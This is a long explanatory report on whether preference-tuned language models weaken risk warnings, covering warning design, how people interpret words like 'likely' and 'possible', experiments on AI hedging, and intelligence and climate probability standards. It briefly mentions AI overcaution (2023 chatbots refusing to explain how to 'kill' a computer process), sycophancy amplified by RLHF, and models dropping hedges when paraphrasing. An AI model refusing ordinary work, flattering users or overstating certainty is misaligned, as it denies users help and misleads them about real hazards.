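# Do preference-tuned language models weaken risk warnings?

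## What makes a warning strong, and what preference tuning does

Preference tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same question, have people or other models pick the better one, and train the model to produce answers more like the preferred ones. This affects the tone, length, layout and content of answers, so it may also affect risk warnings, which alert readers to hazards such as a medicine's side effects or a coming flood. People ask language models to summarise, translate and simplify existing warnings, and they also ask questions that a good answer would include a warning for. Whether preference tuning weakens these warnings is an open empirical question, and answering it requires first defining "weaker".

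### The components of a warning

A leaflet for an invented drug has this warning at the top: "This drug causes serious liver damage in about 1 in 100 patients. If your skin or eyes turn yellow, stop taking it and call your doctor immediately." Each version below changes only one component.

| Component changed | New version |
| --- | --- |
| Stated probability | "This drug may cause serious liver damage. If your skin or eyes turn yellow, stop taking it and call your doctor immediately." |
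| Severity | "This drug causes liver problems in about 1 in 100 patients. If your skin or eyes turn yellow, stop taking it and call your doctor immediately." |
| Urgency | "This drug causes serious liver damage in about 1 in 100 patients. If your skin or eyes turn yellow, stop taking it and call your doctor when convenient." |
| Instruction to act | "This drug causes serious liver damage in about 1 in 100 patients. Yellow skin or eyes need immediate attention." |
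| Prominence | The original wording, moved to the ninth of ten bullet points, below headache and dry mouth |

A fact-checker looking only for false claims about the drug would probably pass all five, but each could give a patient a different idea of the danger or of what to do about it. Warning strength is how likely, severe and urgent a reader thinks a hazard is after reading the warning, and how clearly the warning says what to do. Prominence affects all of these, because a reader who skips a warning in the ninth bullet point takes in none of it. Since the definition depends on the reader, a count of words such as "may" is at best a proxy for warning strength.

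These components come from older research on product labels and public alerts. In *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation*, Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson (2002) reviewed two decades of experiments and listed four parts of an effective warning: a signal word such as DANGER, the hazard, the consequences, and directions for avoiding it. They advised stating the consequences explicitly, as in "Severe lung injury can result" rather than "You could be injured". In the studies they reviewed, explicit wording was associated with higher perceived danger and a stronger intention to act carefully. In *This needs to be told to everyone*, Anbari, Massey and colleagues (2025) used the same four parts in the warnings they tested about alcohol and breast cancer.

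That list has no separate entries for probability and urgency, but emergency management treats them separately. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2*, an industry standards body's data format for public alerts, has separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty, which together mark a message as more or less emphatic. It also has fields for the recommended action and a short headline, because some devices display only the headline. ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, has also adopted the format, and its *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014) describes it as a template based on academic research and practical experience.

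The US drug regulator's warnings about Veozah, a medicine for hot flashes, contain all five components. In September 2024 the agency warned that the drug can cause "rare but serious liver injury", and told patients with symptoms to stop taking it immediately and contact their prescriber (FDA, 2024). In December it added a Boxed Warning, its most prominent kind, and kept the words "rare" and "serious".

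A warning can also affect readers' reactions in different ways. One experiment in the review *Nature and Potential Impact of Alcohol Health Warning Labels* compared moderately severe with highly severe warnings. The highly severe ones raised people's motivation to drink less, but also made them more likely to avoid and resist the label. Severity made no difference to visual attention or to how susceptible people felt to health risks. In *Warning Messages in Crisis Communication*, a study of alerts about severe weather and violent acts, participants rated the hazard as slightly less severe after a warning but thought themselves more likely to be affected. The researchers suggested that advice on how to protect themselves had made people feel prepared. A single score for warning strength would average out these differences, and a study that measures only one component cannot establish that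 a warning as a whole has become weaker.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

The word "may" in the first row of the table is ambiguous, and this causes trouble throughout the subject. "This drug may cause liver damage" could mean that the drug damages the liver in one patient out of a thousand, or that a few case reports suggest a link nobody has confirmed. From a chatbot, it could also mean that the model has a poor basis for its answer, even though a textbook would settle the matter.

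The Veozah warning distinguishes how likely the harm is from how confident the FDA is that the drug can cause it. The FDA based its September update on a single patient whose liver tests were normal before treatment and far above normal within 40 days. The prescriber looked for other causes and found none, and the values recovered after the patient stopped the drug. The agency concluded that the drug had caused the injury, but said it could not determine how likely any given patient was to suffer the side effects.

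Readers often confuse how likely a harm is with how certain the evidence is. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, recall the alarm in 2015 when the International Agency for Research on Cancer placed processed meat in its top group of carcinogens. The classification concerned whether processed meat can cause cancer, but many people thought it described how much cancer it causes. The researchers also gave nine models simulated predictions and asked them to choose one phrase for how likely an event was and another for how uncertain the prediction was. GPT-5.4, the best of the nine, scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood but only 0.37 on uncertainty, or 0.57 under a different measure of uncertainty. Official alerts can also mix the two, since the "certainty" field in the OASIS alerting format mostly codes the chance of the event, with "Likely" meaning anything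 above roughly 50%.

A model's confidence in its own answer is a separate matter. Researchers call a model calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 45% confidence are right about 45% of the time. A hedge is a word or phrase, such as "possibly", that lowers the certainty a statement expresses. A booster, such as "definitely", raises it, and a plain statement has neither. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveys how models express confidence in words and opens with a Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT misidentified news articles 67% of the time and hedged in only 7.5% of its responses.

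Confusing the three in a warning can mislead readers. If a model writes that a drug "may cause liver damage" because it is unsure whether it remembers the drug correctly, the reader is likely to conclude that the damage is rare. If it removes "may" from a sentence based on two case reports, the warning sounds stronger but claims more than the evidence supports.

### Warnings passed on, warnings issued, and disclaimers

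When a model summarises or translates a warning, its output can be compared with the original. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term certainty distortion for a change in expressed certainty during a rewrite that was meant to keep the meaning. They treat it as separate from factual error and from calibration. Their opening example is a radiology report that gave chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, as one possible explanation among others for a finding on a chest X-ray. Qwen3, a small open model, dropped the hedge in its paraphrase and attributed the finding to the disease. The added certainty removed the reader's cue to consider the other explanations, which weakened the warning if one of them was more dangerous.

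When a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, the model has to decide for itself whether to warn, and there is no such original to check its answer against. A researcher then needs something else to compare the answer with, such as the medical evidence, an expert's answer, or the same model's answer at an earlier stage of training. Omitted warnings also become a bigger concern, and they leave no altered sentence to find.

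Disclaimers need to be treated separately from warnings in both cases. A disclaimer, such as "I am not a doctor," states the limits of the AI system, while a warning concerns a hazard in the world. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, researchers had a medical assistant tell users not to substitute its advice for talking to a physician. That is useful advice, but it doesn't tell users about a specific hazard such as liver damage. A study that counts both disclaimers and warnings as caution would miss a model losing its hazard warnings while keeping its disclaimers, or the reverse.

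### How a language model gets its manner

A base model is a network trained only to predict text, much of it from the internet. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a prompt that asks for the capital of France. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because questions often come in lists. Its training text presumably included drug leaflets, forum gossip and court filings, and it can continue any of them, so it has no fixed way of giving warnings.

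Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model to respond like an assistant. Developers show the model example questions with good answers, and it learns to imitate those answers piece by piece. When asked for the capital of France, the resulting SFT model answers that it is Paris. The model can also learn any habits of caution in the example answers.

Preference tuning uses comparisons because raters find it easier to choose between two answers than to give one a consistent mark out of ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this switch from marks to comparisons as the central move in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer by predicting how much raters would like it. The language model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring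 kinds of answer more probable. A penalty discourages the language model from moving too far from its starting version. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

The raters need not be human. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), another textbook, reports that developers increasingly use a stronger model to supply the preferences. The book contrasts preference tuning with training on checkable answers, where a program can confirm that code compiles or that a sum is right. No program can confirm in the same way that a warning should have said "often" instead of "may", so its wording has to be judged by a rater's preference or a written guideline.

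Raters usually choose between whole answers without giving a reason. If the winning answer was friendlier, better organised and softer about the risk, the reward model may learn to reward all three traits. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists biases that RLHF can amplify, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a preference for long answers. Lambert describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style. Changes in style can still affect warnings, because much of a warning's strength depends on hedges, order and emphasis.

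It is hard to attribute an effect to preference tuning alone. OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with a simple sequence of SFT on roughly 10,000 examples, then a reward model, then RLHF. Leading models now go through many rounds of several kinds of training, and their developers do not publish the details. Lambert discusses chatbots that refused in 2023 to explain how to "kill" a computer process, which many users blamed on too much RLHF. He considers it inaccurate to blame the training method, and points to the guidelines behind the data and the settings of the deployed product. Observing a finished chatbot can show what users receive, but not which training stage produced it. The cleanest test compares an SFT model with the same model after preference tuning, on the same prompts.

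### What tuning might do to a warning

One hypothesis is that tuning makes warnings vaguer. "Causes serious liver damage in about 1 in 100 patients" would become "may affect the liver in some people", which is unlikely to offend and hard to mark wrong. Lambert lists hedging among the common signs of over-tuning in early chat models, and Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that models used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" whatever the numbers were.

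The opposite hypothesis is that tuning makes models sound more certain. Lambert says over-tuning also produces answers that sound confident but are no more helpful. Ulmer and colleagues cite work in which reward models scored hedged statements below plain ones. When Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite scientific and medical sentences, most were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the expressed certainty as to lower it. All five had already been tuned, so the result cannot show whether tuning caused this tendency. Raising certainty strengthens a warning when "may damage the liver" becomes "damages the liver", but weakens it when "is probably safe" becomes "is safe".

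Tuning might instead flatten a warning's emotional tone without changing the stated odds of harm. Raters may like a calm, supportive manner, which tends to leave out words like "serious" and "immediately". A study of hedges and boosters would not detect this change, because the warning would lose severity and urgency rather than certainty.

A warning might also be left out, or placed where few people will see it. Lambert prints two answers to a question about better sleep to illustrate how formats have changed, not as an experiment. The short one, from an early language model, has no warning. The long modern one has headings, lists and a bold summary, and ends with a mild caution that for persistent or severe problems "it can be worth talking with a clinician". Wogalter and colleagues reported that clutter around a warning changes how long people take to find it, which gives some reason to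 worry about long answers.

Finally, the effect of preference tuning may vary with the raters, written guidelines and subject matter. Lambert observes that the choice of preference data usually matters more than small differences between training methods. One developer's tuning could therefore strengthen medical warnings while another's weakens them, and an average near zero across models would hide both effects.

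## Experiments on how people read "likely", "possible" and "may"

A warning's strength depends on what the reader concludes from it, so a claim that tuning weakens warnings needs evidence about readers as well as models. For more than half a century, psychologists have asked people what probability they take words like "likely" and "possible" to mean. More recently, researchers have measured what people do when an AI system hedges.

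### How far readings of one word spread

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports. Each sentence contained "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", as in a forecast that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" get worse. Participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the report writers had in mind. The best estimates averaged 73% for "likely" and 29% for "unlikely", but they varied widely between individuals, with standard deviations of 13 percentage points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". Adding "very" to either word barely changed the standard deviation.

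US intelligence agencies have an official table that assigns a probability range to each of these words, and the researchers compared participants' interpretations with it. They scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official range by the total span of the two. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would score 53%, because the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they span. Participants who saw only the words averaged 32%, and printing the official range beside the word roughly doubled that.

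Readers disagree even more about "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), which compares language models with human readers, describes a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. People in those studies broadly agreed about most of the words but split over "possible", which some put near zero and others near 50%. The average, about 37%, therefore describes few of them. "Possible" can mean merely that something isn't impossible, or that it might well happen, and a patient who reads that liver damage is "possible" could understand it either way.

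The systematic review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found 24 studies that asked people to put numbers on a total of 145 probability terms. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, but answers varied widely both between studies and between people in the same study. The FDA used "rare" to describe the liver injury linked to Veozah. A reader who takes that word to mean 10% pictures ten times the risk in the invented leaflet's "about 1 in 100 patients". Replacing a small number with a vague word can therefore make a hazard seem more likely, so vaguer warnings are not necessarily weaker.

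This spread can arise because individuals find a phrase vague or because they disagree about what it means. In 1986 Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues proposed a method that separates the two. A participant rates how well each of a series of percentages fits a phrase, and the ratings form a curve called a membership function. A broad curve indicates vagueness, while curves that peak in different places for different people indicate disagreement. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several literature reviews concluded that each person interprets such phrases fairly consistently but that people differ substantially from each other. One person might always take "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%, in which case no choice of word could convey the same chance to both.

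Some surveys show more agreement. *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (Sileo and Moens, 2022) uses one in which 123 people assigned probabilities to such words. The median for "highly likely" was 90%, give or take 8 points, and Sileo and Moens conclude that people tend to agree. That conclusion fits the narrow spread for "very likely" in Wintle and colleagues' experiment better than it fits the results for "unlikely" or "possible". Drug warnings and flood alerts often concern low-probability outcomes, where readers seem to agree least.

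### Why the same word means more when the news is worse

People also tend to read a probability word as a higher chance when it describes a more serious medical condition or side effect. Psychologists call this the severity effect or severity bias. It makes the strength of a warning harder to judge from wording alone, because the same reader may take "possible" to mean a higher chance before "liver failure" than before "headache".

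An alternative explanation is that people adjust for how common the outcome is. *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions* reports two experiments, one with professional weather forecasters judging medical situations and one with students judging matched forecasts. Both groups gave words like "possible" a higher number when the event was more common. Serious illnesses are often rarer than mild ones, though, so this adjustment would usually work against the severity effect. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton found that perceived severity and perceived frequency both mattered, and that neither explained all the differences between contexts. They suggested that severe events draw people's attention to higher probabilities, which they called a worry effect.

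Bonnefon and Villejoubert, in *Tactful or Doubtful?* (2006), proposed that readers are instead allowing for politeness. People often say "possibly" or "maybe" to soften an unwelcome remark. Someone who says your bad breath is "possibly" why people avoid you is probably not expressing doubt. In one study of American English cited in the paper, speakers used 39% of probability terms this way. A patient might likewise suspect that a doctor who says "possibly" about something terrible is fairly sure of it and trying to be kind.

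To test this, they asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise for deafness. Insomnia and deafness were about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and then chose whether the doctor had said "possibly" because of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully. The table gives the average percentage that participants thought fitted best.

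| Participants' explanation for "possibly" | Insomnia | Deafness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| All participants | 59% | 67% |

Participants read "possibly" as 8 points more likely for deafness than for insomnia. Among people who chose the same explanation, ratings for the two conditions were almost the same, but 60% chose tact for deafness and 17% did for insomnia. That difference is enough to reproduce the overall gap. For deafness, the 60% who chose tact averaged 74 and the other 40% averaged 55, which gives a combined average of about 66. The same calculation for insomnia gives about 59. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure in both cases, the severity effect disappeared.

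This is good evidence that tact matters, but participants chose their explanation after giving their ratings. Someone who had given deafness a high number might have picked tact to justify it. The researchers also dropped 131 people who thought insomnia was the worse news. The experiment tested only one word, and the size of the effect may differ between words, since the researchers expected "probable" to seem less like a polite softener than "possible".

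People sometimes do understate risks to be tactful, as some readers suspect. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, asked 132 Americans to tell a friend about a 50% chance that a newly bought used car would break down, and a 50% chance that the friend's shares would lose value. Participants picked one of seven phrases, from "a very small probability" to "quite probable", then gave their reason. About 42% of the reasons were social, either to be tactful or to be cautious in case the prediction turned out wrong. In the car scenario, 51% of those who said they were being tactful chose a phrase that suggests a chance below 50%, compared with 14% of those who said they only wanted to convey the probability. For the shares, the figures were 27% and 6%.

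Readers can't just add a few points to every hedge, because about a third of the tactful speakers in the same experiment, and about a third of the informative ones, overstated the chance of bad news. A few participants wrote that they had exaggerated deliberately, as a precaution. The subgroups were also small, and only 35 people gave tact as their reason in the car scenario.

Tact is unlikely to be the only cause of context effects. Windschitl and Weber, in *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70% — right?*, gave people descriptions of events along with experts' numerical forecasts, then asked them to rate how certain the events seemed on scales without numbers. Changing the context changed these ratings, even though the forecast was a number. The results suggest that an event can feel more certain because it seems typical of its setting, independently of how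 common people think it is. This explanation doesn't depend on the speaker's motives, so it could apply to an anonymous leaflet as well as to a family doctor.

None of these experiments tested whether readers treat a chatbot's hedges as tact. Users who think of the chatbot as a polite adviser might put its "possibly" down to tact, as they would a doctor's, while those who think of it as a calculator might take the word at face value.

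### Same odds, opposite conclusions

Two phrases can stand for the same probability and still lead people to different decisions. Consider two warnings about the invented drug:

- "There is a small chance that this drug damages the liver."
- "It is unlikely that this drug damages the liver."

A reader told that there is "some possibility" of damage is likely to think about how it might happen, while a reader told that damage is "unlikely" is likely to think about why it probably won't. The psychologists Teigen and Brun call this property of phrases directionality. "Some possibility" and "a small chance" are positive phrases, which focus attention on the outcome occurring, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "quite uncertain" are negative.

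Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group read that a medical treatment had "some possibility" of being effective, and another read that its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A control group had given the two phrases the same numerical probability, but almost three times as many people endorsed the treatment after reading the positive phrase. For the same reason, a positive phrase about a side effect, such as "some possibility", should make people more cautious than a negative one.

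Directionality may also help explain why readers' interpretations of "unlikely" vary so much. Wintle and colleagues suggest that a positive phrase gives readers reasons to consider, whereas a negative phrase draws attention to an outcome not happening without naming an alternative. They also point out that people are more likely to notice events that happen than events that don't, and so get less practice at judging what "unlikely" means.

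Some people go further and treat "unlikely" as close to "never". The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research by Teigen and colleagues in which people associated "unlikely" and "improbable" mostly with outcomes that had never occurred. Asked for an "improbable" exam grade, people tended to name one that no student had received, rather than one that a few had. This seems to conflict with the average of 29% for "unlikely" in the intelligence sentences, but there people turned the word into a number, whereas here they picked an outcome that the word describes. A reader could say that "unlikely" means 20% or 30% and still picture something that won't happen.

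The wording used to describe an event's probability can also change how readers judge the quality of the evidence. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) ran eight experiments with 4,150 participants, comparing negative terms such as "unlikely" with positive ones such as "a small probability". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, recommends negative terms for low-probability outcomes. When participants read the negative terms, they thought that scientists agreed less and that the statements were less evidence-based, although the odds were equivalent.

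In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), Juanchich said that communities cannot safely ignore a 20% chance of extreme sea-level rise, and that the label "unlikely" could lead people to underestimate the danger and to back fewer measures against it. That is a plausible extension of the results, but people who perceive less agreement among scientists may still prepare for the risk.

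If a model changes "a small chance of flooding" to "flooding is unlikely", a reader might be more willing to leave the car in an underground garage, even though both phrases express roughly the same odds. A test that converted each phrase to a number would find little or no change.

### How people respond when an AI hedges

These experiments all concerned human speakers or official reports, but Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied hedges from an AI agent called Marvin. They told 25 participants in the United States that Marvin was answering hard trivia questions about capital cities, and showed them only the beginning of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's", without the city. Participants then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later, based on little besides the wording.

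They relied on Marvin 89% of the time after a booster and 86% of the time after a plain statement, but only about 10% of the time after a hedge. A plain "It's" thus had almost the same effect as "I'm certain it's". Individual phrases show how steep the drop was:

| Beginning of Marvin's answer | Share who relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
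| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "It is possible it's" | 20% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It could be" | 8% |

With 25 people, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences mean little. "It's very likely it's" scored 56%, below plain "likely", but that difference is probably noise. The gap between "likely" and "probable" is harder to dismiss, since it amounts to 11 people and most dictionaries treat the words as near-synonyms. Perhaps "It is probable it's" sounded odd. The results measure which of two actions people chose, not how likely they thought the answer was to be right. Someone who gives an answer a 40% chance of being right might look it up, and so might someone who gives it a 5% chance.

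In the next part of the study, new groups of 25 people answered 50 questions each and learned after every round whether Marvin had been right. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got no points for looking the answer up. When Marvin always used boosters with correct answers and hedges with wrong ones, participants soon learned the pattern and made the right choice 97% of the time.

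False certainty had a more lasting effect than needless hedging. Among the first 20 rounds, one group saw five wrong answers with boosters, and another saw five correct answers with hedges. The remaining 30 rounds were well calibrated for both. After needless hedges, participants recovered fully and made the right choice in 98% of the later rounds. After false certainty, they reached only 86% and also relied slightly more on hedged answers, all of which were wrong. If this carries over to warnings, a model that sometimes sounds too sure could also make people less likely to heed its later cautions. However, participants only lost a point in a trivia game, and people might react differently after a harmful mistake about medicines.

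Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, used a task in which people had more information to judge by. In recorded sessions, a human had described puzzle pieces to an AI model, which chose from 24 similar-looking pieces that the human couldn't see. The researchers showed these exchanges to 210 people in the United Kingdom and asked whether they would accept each choice, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. The AI had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. Different groups saw different versions of its messages:

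| Version of the AI's message | Accepted correct choices | Accepted wrong choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the chosen piece | 79% | 57% |
| With the description, plus hedges on about half of the wrong choices | 74% | 36% |
| With the description, plus hedges wherever the model was most uncertain | 60% | 50% |

People who saw the original messages couldn't tell right choices from wrong ones at all. Describing the piece helped considerably, and adding hedges to wrong choices helped further. Acceptance of the hedged wrong choices fell from 59% to 34%. But the researchers knew the right answers and hedged only mistakes, which a deployed system couldn't do. When they placed hedges according to the model's uncertainty, 13 of the 42 hedged choices were correct, and acceptance of those fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the hedged mistakes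 fell from 57% to 41%, a difference too small to rule out chance.

Hedges had a much weaker effect in the puzzle experiment than in the trivia game. Puzzle participants went ahead with a wrong choice despite the hedge a third of the time, whereas Zhou and colleagues' trivia participants relied on hedged answers only a tenth of the time. The puzzle participants could compare the description of the piece with the instruction and judge for themselves. The trivia participants didn't see the answer, so they had almost nothing but the hedge to judge by. People reading a health answer are usually in between, since they can see the content but often can't check it.

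Poelitz and colleagues also asked readers how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to be right. For wrong choices with well-placed hedges, apparent confidence fell by 50 points on a 100-point scale, from about 86 to 36. The perceived chance of being right fell by only 17 points, from 63 to 46, so readers noticed the hedges but did not doubt the content to the same degree. A study that measures only how certain a text sounds could therefore overstate how much hedging changes what people believe.

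### Adding and deleting hedges in a warning

When a model deletes a hedge, readers are likely to treat the result as certain. This is most dangerous when the sentence is meant to reassure. If a model changes "these two medicines are probably safe together" to "these two medicines are safe together", the new sentence contains no booster such as "definitely" and doesn't look overconfident, but Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that far fewer readers would check with a pharmacist. This is a practical concern because Belem and colleagues found that rewriting tends to raise certainty.

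Adding a hedge has a less predictable effect. Suppose a model changes "you will likely lose your hearing" to "you will possibly lose your hearing". The average reading is 73% for "likely" and about 37% for "possible" in the pooled data, so a researcher using these averages would predict that the perceived risk falls by 36 points. But the French participants who heard that they would "possibly" go deaf put the chance at 67%, which would make the fall only 6 points. The three figures come from different languages and methods, so neither result is a real estimate, but they show how far a prediction from a word list could be off when the outcome is serious.

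The drop could also be larger than the list predicts. A reader who takes "possible" to mean "not impossible" would put the chance near zero, and one who sees "unlikely" may stop thinking about the hazard. The average across readers could then stay about the same even if some became more worried and others ignored the warning.

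## Standards that fix the meaning of probability and hazard words

An estimative-language standard is an official table that ties each probability word to a range of percentages. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists use them so that readers don't have to guess what "likely" means. Makers of safety labels and senders of public alerts have similar rules for words that describe hazards. When a warning follows one of these standards, anyone can work out how a change of wording alters its official meaning. Psychologists have tested whether readers notice such changes.

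### The "serious possibility" of an invasion

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies estimated that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed that the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

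Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, set out to fix the meanings of probability words. They first listed 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but the evidence in intelligence work could rarely support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers and settled on five levels of probability.

| Phrase | Chance | Give or take about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
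| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible", which was not one of his five steps, for important events that were neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody could estimate. He accepted "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms, and banned modifiers such as "serious" and "distinct" with any of these words. By this rule, "this drug may damage the liver" would mean that nobody can estimate the odds. Kent also warned that "possible" would stop alerting readers if writers used it for unimportant events.

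Kent noticed that a correct word could still mislead. If an important event has a 30% chance, he wrote, calling it "improbable" will probably sound more negative than the writer intends. He could suggest no solution except using more words. Teigen and Brun later studied this problem as directionality.

Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", resisted the idea. One accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". They also argued that many readers were poets too, and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word. Kent admitted this and gave up on printing the table in every estimate. Wark found general agreement about "probable" and much disagreement about other expressions in a companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*. In its later introduction to Kent's essay, the CIA concedes that his efforts to put numbers on judgements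 "did not prevail".

### Three current tables

Official interest in the problem returned after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. According to the National Intelligence University, a US government college, these events led Congress to order checks on whether intelligence reports expressed uncertainty properly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, now requires analysts to choose from a fixed list of probability terms. The list is in its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

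The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the Probability Yardstick that British analysts use. The IPCC's scale comes from *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010).

| US intelligence (ICD 203) | UK intelligence (Probability Yardstick) | Climate science (IPCC) |
| --- | --- | --- |
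| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
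| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

The IPCC's categories overlap, so everything "very likely" is also "likely". The British ranges have gaps between them, so no phrase covers a chance of exactly 50%.

Only chances between 66% and 75% count as "likely" in all three tables. Suppose climate scientists put the chance of a severe heatwave at 95%. Under the IPCC scale, they can call it "likely", although "very likely" is more precise. If someone copies "likely" into a US intelligence report, a reader who follows the American table will put the chance at no more than 80%, at least 15 points too low. An American analyst could also use "likely" for a 58% chance, but in an IPCC report the word would mean at least 66%.

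A writer also can't always find the right replacement in the new table. The IPCC's "likely" extends across the American "likely", "very likely" and "almost certain", so a writer who knows only that the source said "likely" can't tell which to choose. "At least 66%" would be accurate but clumsy.

A change of word can also weaken a warning while the probability stays the same. Under their respective standards, a British analyst would call a 40% chance of an attack "a realistic possibility", whereas an American analyst would call it "unlikely". The British phrase draws attention to the attack, while the American one draws attention to the chance that it won't happen. A model that converted the British report into American terms could therefore leave readers less worried without making a numerical error.

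These tables also suit some warnings badly because they cover probability alone, so a 1% risk of liver failure gets the same phrase as a 1% risk of a headache. The liver damage in the invented leaflet, which affects about 1 in 100 patients, would be "almost no chance" in the American table and a "remote chance" in the British one. Those phrases may be reasonable for a forecast of a coup, but a doctor would be unlikely to use them for a serious side effect that will injure 1,000 of every 100,000 patients.

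### Why likelihood and confidence stay apart

All three organisations use a second scale for the quality of the evidence. IPCC authors rate their confidence in a finding from "very low" to "very high", depending on how good and how consistent the evidence is. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to treat these ratings as probabilities. People can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, because they understand coins well. For the same reason, authors may not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

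The two scales still depend on each other. IPCC authors should give the likelihood of an event only when they have high or very high confidence in it, and they then needn't mention confidence. An informed reader can therefore take an unqualified "likely" in an IPCC report as a sign of good evidence. A model that added "although this remains uncertain" when summarising the finding would introduce a doubt that the authors had ruled out.

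ODNI goes further and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. An analyst who writes "We have low confidence that an attack is unlikely" means that an attack probably won't happen but the evidence is thin. A reader could conclude that an attack is fairly likely. Under the rule, the analyst would write, "An attack is unlikely. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have few sources." Merging those two sentences in a summary would bring back the confusion, and dropping the second would hide the thin evidence, which is a good reason to prepare anyway.

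In Britain, analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating also reflects how volatile the situation is, so it can alert readers that a judgement may soon change.

Experts don't always apply these distinctions well. *Confident, likely, or both*, an analysis of three IPCC special reports, recounts criticism that authors had used the scales inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remained unclear. It also found that the use of confidence terms had continued to increase markedly. This makes summaries harder to check against the official ranges, because "high confidence" doesn't correspond to any percentage.

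### Signal words and coded alerts

Labels on machines and chemicals often begin with a signal word in capitals. ANSI Z535, the American series of standards for safety signs and labels, defines three for hazards that can injure people:

| Signal word | What happens if people don't avoid the hazard |
| --- | --- |
| DANGER | It will cause death or serious injury |
| WARNING | It could cause death or serious injury |
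| CAUTION | It could cause minor or moderate injury |

DANGER and WARNING differ only in how probable the injury is, while WARNING and CAUTION differ in how severe it is. None of the three words corresponds to a percentage. The probability is that of injury if someone fails to avoid the hazard, so an electrical cabinet can carry a DANGER label even if hardly anyone will open it.

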